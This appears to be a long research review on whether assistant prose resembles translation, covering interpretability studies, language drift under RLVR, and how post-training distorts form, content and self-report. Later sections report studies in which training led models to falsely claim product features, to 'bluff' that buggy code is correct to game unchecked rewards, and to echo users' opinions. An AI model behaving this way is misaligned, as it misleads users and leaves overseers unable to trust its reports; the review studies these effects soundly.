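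The lens often showed nouns and verbs in English first, but in Aya and Llama 3.1 70B it seldom did so for articles and prepositions. When Llama continued a French sentence about a boat, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*, but no English before *du* or *le*. Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards chosen topics by adding vectors to their internal states. Vectors computed from English sentences worked better than vectors computed from sentences in the output language, which suggests that the English-like states affect the output.

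The split between kinds of words makes internal English a weaker explanation for why detectors flagged assistants' German and Spanish, because those detectors rely heavily on small grammatical words. Internal English could still affect such words indirectly, since English nouns and verbs wouldn't prompt a model to add *auch*, just as an English source text doesn't prompt a translator to add it.

### When the second step fails

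If a model first finds an answer and then translates it into the requested language, it should sometimes find the right answer but fail to translate it. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for such failures by having two models translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into each of 36 languages. They counted a word as solved if some layer before the last produced a correct equivalent in any language except the source.

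| | Aya 23 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers that were already correct earlier in a different language | 92.6% | 91.6% |
| Correct middle-layer answers that were in English | 30.7% | 48.5% |
| Language pairs in which translation caused most of the failures | 65% | 78% |

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 words wrong, and 40 of those 60 had a correct equivalent in an earlier layer. The translation step then accounts for two thirds of the failures. Translation failures were especially common when the target language had little training data.

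The scoring favours the hypothesis, though, because an earlier layer is counted as correct if it produces the right word in any of dozens of languages, while the last layer is scored on one attempt in one language. The task was also translation, so signs of translation inside the models are unsurprising.

Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, found the same kind of failure in questions of fact. When they asked Llama-2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, its middle layers gave "Ottawa" but its output was the Chinese for Toronto. Using a shortcut to skip the last layers' computation made the answers more accurate. Turning Ottawa into Toronto would be a plain error in translation, so this is better evidence of a separate wording step than the detour through "flower".

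### How English is the middle?

In both of Bafna and colleagues' models, less than half of the correct middle-layer answers were in English, and most of the rest were in other well-resourced languages. Model size also seems to matter. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (Lim, Aji and Cohn, 2025) tested models with between 2 and 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in many languages. In the middle layers of the smaller models, the English wording of the answers tended to be more probable than the wording in the question's own language. In the larger models, the wording in the question's own language tended to be more probable. If that trend continued in today's much larger models, they would translate less.

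The answer also depends on the method used. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several methods to the same internal states. The logit lens showed the most English. A method that compares each state with clusters typical of different languages showed less, as did the tuned lens, which learns a correction for every layer. The tuned lens may understate the English, since its training pushes it towards the model's final output. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that none of these methods directly reveals a single internal language.

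That is still consistent with the two-step picture, but it makes it less certain what language, if any, the first step uses. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) followed features from layer to layer in models built for the purpose, and also found a representation shared by all the languages, with language-specific processing in later layers.

These findings do little to explain why English answers might sound translated. Whatever the internal form is, most of these studies put it closer to English than to other languages. If distance from that form made prose sound translated, English output would sound the least translated.

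### A workspace that fluent prose can do without

Anthropic's researchers refined the logit lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The logit lens assumes that a given direction means the same thing in every layer, which is often false in the earlier ones. The new method, the J-lens, estimates how a small change to the state in one layer would affect the model's final states, now and later in the text, averaged over a thousand prompts. It applies this average before reading out words:

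p = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here J is the averaged effect for that layer, and "norm" is a rescaling step that the model also applies before its real output. If J changes nothing, the formula gives the logit lens. "J-space" refers to the part of the state that a few of these word-linked directions can capture. It holds about 25 directions at a time and accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the states.

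Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the model was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", its middle layers contained the English word "big" as well as the Chinese answer. Replacing "big" with "long" in those layers made the model answer with the Chinese word for "long". The English-linked state therefore helped determine the Chinese output, as the first two premises would predict.

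Another experiment points the other way. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. To continue in Spanish, it clearly used the fact that the text was Spanish, but it didn't take that fact from the J-space.

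The researchers then removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, except any that matched the model's likely next words. Multi-step reasoning collapsed under the heaviest version of this removal. Text prediction changed far less, and grammaticality judgments hardly suffered. Translation was among the tasks on which the model did much worse than a smaller, undamaged model. So translating seems to depend on this store of content much more than continuing a text does. This counts against the idea that all of an assistant's prose is a kind of translation, at least if the J-space is the supposed source.

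The J-lens detects only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so fluent prose may draw on content it misses. The content of the J-space also affects style. With part of the J-space removed, the model could still describe someone waiting by the phone for bad news, but the description read more like a log of events.

### Does post-training only change the wording?

The claim that post-training mainly changes how a model phrases its output resembles the superficial alignment hypothesis of 2023. According to that hypothesis, a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining, and post-training mostly teaches it format and style.

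In *Represented but misread*, Jochen Laubrock tested whether post-training changes what a model represents or how it uses what it represents. The models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states, separated the two kinds of text well. The models' own answers separated them badly, and post-training made the answers worse on average.

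Laubrock then combined the lower layers of one version of a model with the upper layers of another, a technique called stitching. In the two models with published checkpoints for every stage, the change came from weights in the early layers. From the middle of the network onwards, only the states for the question that followed the text carried the change. The model's representation of the text stayed largely intact, so the hypothesis is partly right, but the change began long before the final step. These results concern one-word judgments and may not hold for the style of a paragraph.

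Other results fit the premise less well. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The late components that retrieve an answer had nearly the same average effect in both (0.118 and 0.117), but post-training had amplified earlier components that carry an opinion stated in the prompt. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) found that fine-tuning changed the upper layers most, but changes in the middle layers correlated most strongly with performance gains.

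Post-training also seems to add content. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the J-space already exists in the pretrained model, but it begins to hold the assistant's reactions only after post-training. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol and said the pain had gone, the tuned model's J-space contained "unsafe" and "dangerous" as it read the message, while the base model's contained "pain" and "feels". When users mentioned a bereavement while asking about something practical, words of sympathy appeared earlier in the tuned model than in the base model, although both expressed sympathy in their answers.

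This complicates the comparison with translation. When an assistant ends an e-mail with thanks that nobody asked for, a translation scholar would call the thanks an addition. But if post-training had already put gratitude into the model's internal state, the thanks would be a faithful translation of an odd source.

Researchers could test the premise on prose by stitching a base model's lower layers to a tuned model's upper layers, then building a second hybrid the other way around. Both hybrids would continue the same stories and articles. If the premise is right, nominalizations and stock phrases should be more common in the hybrid with the tuned upper layers. Laubrock's results give some reason to expect a less clear-cut result.

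### The reasoning trace as a source text

In reasoning models, the reasoning trace is a more literal candidate for a source text. The model writes this trace before answering, often at a length of hundreds of tokens, and draws on it in the answer. Because the trace is itself text, a researcher could compare it with the answer sentence by sentence.

To work as a source, the trace should reach a conclusion that the answer then expresses. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted several models after each sentence of their traces and forced an immediate answer. With Qwen3-4B, a small model, the forced answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens of reasoning on average. Stopping early could save about 500 tokens per query with a 2% loss of accuracy.

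So the conclusion often comes first, and much of the trace explains it. An early answer that never changes could also be a first guess that the later reasoning checks and confirms, in which case the extra tokens are more useful than they look. Either way, the models had settled on an option letter, a number, a search query or a choice of tool. An answer like "Option C" contains no connectives or hedges, so the sentences in a long explanation of it must come from somewhere else.

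### Traces that drift from human language

If a reasoning model's traces stopped resembling ordinary language, the model would have to translate them, in a fairly strict sense, into normal prose for the user. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) studies how this might happen during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

They define a model's language drift as its average divergence from human language:

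LD(π) = average over prompts x of Σ P(z, y|x) · log [P(z, y|x) / π(z, y|x)]

The sum runs over every possible pair of trace z and answer y. P is the pair's probability in human language, and π is its probability under the model. The drift is zero if P and π are equal for every pair, and very large if the model almost never produces something that people often write.

Sullivan and Koller prove three theorems. The first is that drift has no upper limit under RLVR, since a model's traces can change in any way as long as its answers stay just as good. The second is that drift is limited under supervised fine-tuning, which pulls the model towards a fixed set of example texts. The third is that any cap on drift also caps the reward a model can reach.

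The first theorem establishes what training allows, which is much weaker than establishing what it causes. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this and note that a particular fine-tuned model may drift further than a particular RLVR-trained one. The proof also assumes that training optimizes only for correct answers, with no penalty for moving away from a reference model.

The third theorem can have little to do with language, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose people solving a problem all write the same working, then give the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time. A model copies their working word for word and differs only in how often it gets the answer right.

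| Model's share of right answers | Language drift |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.31 |
| 99% | 1.18 |
| 99.9% | 2.09 |

The drift grows without limit as the model's answers approach perfect accuracy, even if a reader would see nothing strange in its prose. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the answers alone can produce this effect, but say it still counts as drift. They argue that if a model follows human working but reaches the right answers on problems people mostly get wrong, it must be using the words in a new sense. But the model could instead write the correct working that a few people write, which anyone could follow.

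Their experiments measured something closer to readability. They trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using either RLVR or supervised fine-tuning, with five runs of each. Then they cut off the models' traces at various points and had three other small models guess the final answer from each fragment, without seeing the question. A negative number in the last two rows means the RLVR traces were harder to follow.

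| | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Readability gap, best versions | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Readability gap, versions of similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and much of its training taught it to stop after its first answer. Llama and Gemma had to learn something new, and theirs were the only traces that became harder to follow. Sullivan and Koller infer that traces drift when a model learns a new task. The RLVR-trained Llama and Gemma models were also worse than the fine-tuned ones at reading traces from their sister runs, as if each had drifted in its own direction.

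Three models and one set of problems are limited evidence. Llama and Gemma also still got most problems wrong, and muddled working is hard to follow in any language. In one published example, the model confuses the price of a dog with the price of grooming it. Sullivan and Koller read this as words changing what they refer to, but it could equally be a mistake.

Habits from the trace may also leak into the answer, which is the more interesting possibility for assistant prose. Sullivan and Koller treat Claudish as a mild case of drift and give the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means only owners can merge. If such phrasing started in the traces, it would be interference in Toury's sense, with a source text the user may never see. Such a leak would also fit the finding that Olmo's Think version wrote more densely than its sister models. Sullivan and Koller's experiments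 can't confirm the leak, because every answer was a number.

A reasoning trace can't be the source of the assistant voice in general, because GPT-4o and the tuned Llama 3 models already had the noun-heavy style and answered without a trace.

### Base models put things into words too

The most serious objection to the fourth premise is that base models also turn internal states into words. They have the same layers as their tuned versions, and their J-space is in place before post-training starts. Yet the base Llama models used nominalizations and participial clauses at much closer to human rates, and *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models matched human behaviour better than their tuned versions in almost every comparison. If putting content into words were enough to produce the assistant voice, base models would have it, and so would people,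 who also often know what they mean before they find the words.

A defender of the translation account can reasonably reply that post-training changes how the model translates, just as a translator may write differently for a cautious new client. But this reply attributes the change in prose to post-training rather than to an internal source. Raters who mark down confusing answers, example answers in a formal style and penalties on length could all shape a model's prose even if it had nothing to translate.

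The idea of an internal source is useful only if it predicts something that these incentives don't. Its one such prediction is that interference should be strongest where the output language is furthest from the internal form, and that base models should show it too. Assistants' German and Spanish fit the first part of this prediction, though translated training data would also explain them. The idea doesn't help explain the assistant voice in English.

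A translator usually has a finished text to reread, while a model produces one token at a time, and each new token affects the next. When the model begins a long answer, much of the content of the last paragraph may not yet exist in any form.

Models prepare some words in advance. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts this as planning only if an internal feature points to a later word and removing the feature affects that word. In a similar experiment by Anthropic's researchers, Claude had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "night", and "fight" was already in its J-space at the start of the second line. When the researchers replaced it with "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme had affected the word before it. Schut and colleagues found a hint of such planning in Dutch, where "growing" appeared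 in the internal states several tokens before the model wrote *kweken*.

Planning may also extend to whole answers. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) used probes on a model's internal states to predict features of its response, such as length, before it had generated a word. But a person could also predict the length from the prompt "write a haiku" without knowing anything about the model's plans. *Before the Choice* (2026) similarly warns that a signal about a model's possible next moves may reflect the model's information about the situation, a real computation of consequences, or a probe that has learned to work out the answer itself.

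Assistant prose can still be compared to translation if its source is unfinished, since scholars treat simultaneous interpreting as translation even though interpreters start before the speaker has finished. But interpreters always work from words they have already heard. The few dozen concepts active in a model have no wording, so they can't leave out an optional "that" or imply a "because". Without a source that leaves something implicit, nobody can tell whether the assistant's "because" is explicitation, an addition or just the first wording of the thought.

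## Distortion: of form, of content and of self-report

Critics who say that post-training distorts an assistant's prose need a baseline to compare it with. They use at least three, often without saying which. Distortion of form is wording that departs from the way people write. Distortion of content is a message that departs from the facts or from what a writer meant. Distortion of self-report is an answer that departs from what the model represents internally.

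Suppose a bridge is closed, and someone who needs to cross it texts an assistant: "is the bridge shut? bet it is". The answers below are invented.

| What the model represents | Answer | What is distorted |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge is closed | "It is worth noting that the bridge is not currently accessible to traffic." | form |
| The bridge is open (old information) | "No, it's open." | content |
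| The bridge is open (old information) | "Yeah, it's shut." | self-report |

In the last row, the model agrees with the user's guess even though its own information contradicts it, and the guess happens to be right. The wording is ordinary and the message is true, so neither a linguist nor a fact-checker would object.

Accuracy can also conflict with faithfulness to the writer's meaning. If a user asks the model to polish the sentence "the bridge is open" when the bridge is closed, changing "open" to "closed" makes the text more accurate but less faithful to the draft.

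### Predicting what people do

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Marcel Binz and colleagues measured how far models depart from human behaviour. They collected transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. In one experiment, participants pressed one key if a string of letters was an English word and another if it wasn't. In the published sample, a participant answered that "seaplane" wasn't a word, so a model that predicts people well has to allow for mistakes.

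Each model assigned a probability p to every human response, and its score was the average of −ln p, where lower is better. Qwen2.5-72B had the best score, 1.557, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 21% per response. The paper then compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their post-trained versions and expressed each gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

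| Post-trained version | Average gap from the base model (d) |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 0.11 |
| Trained for reasoning | 0.14 |
| Trained to process images | 0.07 |

These gaps are small, since researchers usually call even 0.2 a small effect, but the base model did better in almost every direct comparison. The gap for instruction-tuned Qwen models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

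Post-trained models may simply be less random than people. If 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B, a model that gives those same probabilities scores 0.61. A model that puts 99% on A has the same favourite but scores 1.39, which is much worse. Binz and colleagues therefore also checked how often each model's favourite matched the human choice. Reduced randomness alone wouldn't lower this figure, but the post-trained models did worse on it too. Reduced randomness may still explain part of the gap.

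Post-training doesn't always have this effect. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on data from such experiments, became better at predicting people's responses, even in tasks it wasn't trained on (d = 0.28). But post-training usually aims for helpful or correct answers, and by most standards a model that stops rejecting "seaplane" has improved. The responses in the study were mostly choices and ratings, so they provide little direct evidence about prose.

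### What a base model is a baseline for

Base models predict people better in some situations, and tuned models do in others. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 base models with their tuned versions on 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games, such as bargaining over money. The base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Tuned models won by about four to one in single-round games and by about two to one in choices between lotteries. They also won in the opening round of the multi-round games.

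Shapira and colleagues explain this by the difference between how people should act and how they do act. In a simple one-off choice, people often do roughly what a textbook recommends. Over many rounds they retaliate, return favours and react to earlier rounds, and tuned models predict this behaviour less well. The base models still won 105 of 108 comparisons when the prompt asked for a prediction of what a human would do, so the tuned models weren't just giving advice instead of predicting.

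A base model is therefore a reasonable baseline for prediction, with exceptions, but not for honesty, because its training rewards likely text, whether true or false. Given the opening of a fraudster's letter, a good base model continues it as the fraudster would. Tuning a model away from the base model's behaviour could therefore make it more honest or less.

Stated confidence is an example of this difficulty. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) asked base and tuned models multiple-choice questions, then asked how likely each chosen answer was to be correct. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on school science questions (ARC-Easy) and a broad academic test (MMLU). Calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy.

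| Test and version | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, base | 82.2% | 49.2% | 33.0 |
| ARC-Easy, tuned | 82.2% | 90.4% | 8.5 |
| MMLU, base | 64.1% | 48.2% | 16.6 |
| MMLU, tuned | 68.4% | 91.8% | 23.7 |

The base model understated its accuracy and the tuned model overstated it, but on the easier test the tuned model's estimate was much closer to the truth than the base model's. Someone who treated the base model as the undistorted original would still call this change a distortion.

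Tuning looks less favourable when calibration is measured by the probabilities that the models assigned to the answers themselves. Calibration then got worse in all nine comparisons that Proskurina and colleagues made. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports the same trade-off for six models, whose accuracy rose by 3.7 points on average while calibration error rose by 13.1.

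Stated confidence also reflects those internal probabilities poorly, before and after tuning. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 30 models. Across questions, the two correlated at only 0.135 on average. The correlation was slightly higher in tuned models than in base models, but the difference could be due to chance.

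Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel. If a model rates its confidence "9 out of 10" for nearly every answer, the rating can't show which answers are shaky, even if the internal probabilities do. The lost information may still be inside the tuned model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a direction found in the base model's internal states could raise or lower the tuned model's stated confidence.

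### Rewards for false claims

Post-training can distort content in more serious ways. Some of the edited student essays had different conclusions from the drafts, which show what the writers meant. Answers to questions can be checked against the facts, and training for approval can make them less accurate.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Machine Bullshit*, using a simulated shop where an assistant advised customers on which product to buy. The researchers controlled what information the assistant had about the feature each customer wanted. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

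| The assistant's information | Claimed the feature, before | Claimed the feature, after |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's internal belief from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers about the feature. These beliefs changed less than the claims did, so the researchers conclude that training reduced the model's commitment to reporting the truth more than its ability to recognize it. If so, the training distorted both content and self-report. The evidence is limited because the model is small and old, the reward was for immediate satisfaction, and a multiple-choice answer is itself a kind of report.

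Rewards for checkable results can also encourage false claims if part of the answer goes unchecked. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked models to judge whether short Python programs were correct. A model earned a reward r for answering "buggy" only if it supplied an input on which the program failed, but it earned b for answering "correct" without any check. They call answering "correct" for a buggy program a bluff.

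If a model finds a failing input with probability p and earns r for finding one, answering honestly earns pr on average, while bluffing earns b. One model started with p at 0.735. If r were 1 and b were 0.9, it would earn 0.735 on average by answering honestly, about 82% of the 0.9 it would earn by bluffing.

Across programs, logic puzzles and school maths, most runs that started with pr/b well below 1 ended with the model almost always bluffing, and no run that started above 1 did. Some runs that started just below 1 recovered because practice made the honest answers succeed more often. A ratio of 3 was too high, since two models then called about half of the correct programs buggy.

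In one version of the logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to the model's internal states before training. After training with a known reward led the model to bluff, the probe could still read the right answer from those states, which makes this a fairly pure case of distorted self-report.

### Who wrote this text?

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock found a similar gap in ordinary post-trained models, whose answers separated human and AI texts much worse than probes did. Laubrock tested six base models and their tuned versions, all with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The texts were in German and included students' chat messages, local newspaper articles, textbook summaries and AI versions of each.

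The table shows how often an AI text scored as more AI-like than a human one. The percentages were converted for this report from Laubrock's sensitivity scores. Guessing would give 50%, and a lower figure means the human text scored as more AI-like more often than not.

| | Chat messages | Newspaper articles | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes, median across models | 83% | 97% | over 99% |
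| Answers of Qwen3 8B, base | 32% | 40% | 65% |
| Answers of Qwen3 8B, tuned | 29% | 24% | 49% |

Across all the models, tuning lowered the answers' scores in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average fall was about as large as a drop from 50% to 41%.

In the stitching experiment that traced this change to the early layers, both hybrid models scored outside the range of the two originals, so some of the effect may come from the stitching itself. On textbook summaries, the base version of Apertus 1.5 8B scored 62% and the supervised fine-tuned version scored 49%. A hybrid of the base version's first eight layers and the fine-tuned version's remaining 24 scored 66%, and the opposite combination scored 36%.

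The probes don't establish that the models can identify who wrote the texts but fail to report it. A simple classifier that counted words did at least as well, so the probes, which were trained on labelled examples, may have found ordinary differences in vocabulary that the models did not associate with authorship. A probe trained on newspaper articles also tended to rank the chat messages backwards, which suggests that these models have no single representation of "an AI wrote this" that an honest answer could report.

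In 23 of 36 conditions, the model also gave the same verdict on more than 95% of the texts, so most of the scores reflect small shifts in the probability of a verdict that rarely changed.

With negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", tuning had the opposite effect and brought the model's report closer to what it represented. Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in all six base models, but the base version of Apertus output "False" for nearly everything and ranked true statements above false ones in only about 27% of pairs. After supervised fine-tuning, it ranked essentially every pair correctly.

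Laubrock suspected that the direction depends on the training examples. The fine-tuning data of the two models examined contained thousands of requests to judge whether statements were true, but Laubrock found no request to judge authorship. Laubrock then added about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's training. The model became almost perfect on similar news texts but fell to about 34% on chat messages, apparently because it judged chat by the signs of AI news.

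### Playing a part

A model can also take on a character without changing much of what it represents as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B the personas of ten historical figures and five typical people of their eras. It tested the model on claims that these people would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as that light travels through an invisible "aether".

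They trained probes on true and false statements and set the scale so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. They also had the model assert each claim, then challenged the claim or asked a question that depended on it.

| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
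| Training that caused emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Character training starts from a written description of a persona's voice and worldview. It instils this through preference training, then fine-tunes the model on self-descriptions written in character. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on narrow bad examples, such as harmful medical advice. Sturgeon and colleagues tested it with other false claims, including denials of historical atrocities, so its row isn't directly comparable with the others.

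After simple fine-tuning, the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but its probe scores hardly changed. When challenged, it often withdrew a claim but stayed in character, as an actor might. After character training, which changed the model more deeply, it also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before.

The probes may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds. The effect of character training was also weaker on the smaller Qwen 3 8B. The study started from models that were already assistants, so it doesn't show what the original post-training did to them. Still, the results show that how a model talks and what it represents as true can change by very different amounts, depending on the training.

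### Distortion or a voice for the reader?

Editors and translators change wording all the time to help readers, and few people call it distortion. A defender of post-training can likewise describe the assistant voice as a style chosen for readers with no shared background who want a clear answer. The role-playing results make this plausible, since a model can adopt a new voice without adopting new beliefs. Researchers also found rewritten scientific paragraphs clearer than the originals, which is evidence that some readers benefit.

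This is a good defence of changes in form. It is sensible to judge wording by the reader's needs rather than by its resemblance to human writing in general, which nobody asked the assistant to imitate. The defence is weaker when the voice doesn't suit its readers, as when a model makes a newspaper opinion piece more academic.

It fails for the shop assistant. A false claim may satisfy customers more until the product arrives, but no editor could justify it as a matter of style. Inflated confidence is a milder case. A reader might enjoy an assured tone, but stated confidence of 90% is a claim about accuracy, and it misleads if only 68% of the answers are right.

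Translators are also judged on more than the reader's approval, because anyone who knows both languages can check their work against the source. Preference training includes no such check unless developers add one. In the formula that makes a model more likely to use rewarded wordings, truth matters only as far as it affects the reward.

A user's opinion can enter a model's answer in the same way. In the model studied in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, post-training more than doubled the effect of the strongest components that carry a stated opinion. An assistant should respect a user's opinions but still correct factual errors.

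The evidence therefore supports the claim that particular rewards cause distortion, such as those for immediate satisfaction or for verdicts that nobody checks, but not the claim that alignment distorts in general. Tuning also corrected the answers about negation, which is evidence against the general claim.

### What style can reveal about concealment

Prose that resembles a translation can make readers suspect that something was lost or hidden between the model's internal state and the text. Style does carry some information about a text's origins, since interference can point to a source language and a favourite word to a particular model.

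The form of an answer can sometimes carry information about deception too, if there is a suitable comparison. *RogueAI* (2026) analysed 2,269 answers from a dialogue game in Italian, in which agents played either a truthful or a deceptive role. It counted words, hedges, question marks and ellipses, and concluded that such markers form a signature of the deceptive role. But the deceptive agents had instructions to deceive, and the study could compare their answers with truthful ones from the same game. Nothing suggests that the signature would appear in a model that misreports without instructions, or in another language.

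The traits of the assistant voice are poor evidence of concealment because they are present by default. If 90% of honest answers and 90% of concealing answers contain a formal connective, finding one doesn't change the probability of concealment. Changes in style also don't reliably accompany changes in self-report. Proskurina and colleagues found that tuning made a model's explanations of the same answer more alike in every comparison, but changes in the variety of wording did not consistently match changes in calibration.

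Some misreports cannot be detected from style. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment, the models used the word "correct" both for true verdicts on a program and for bluffs. Telling the two apart requires running the program or examining the model's internal states.
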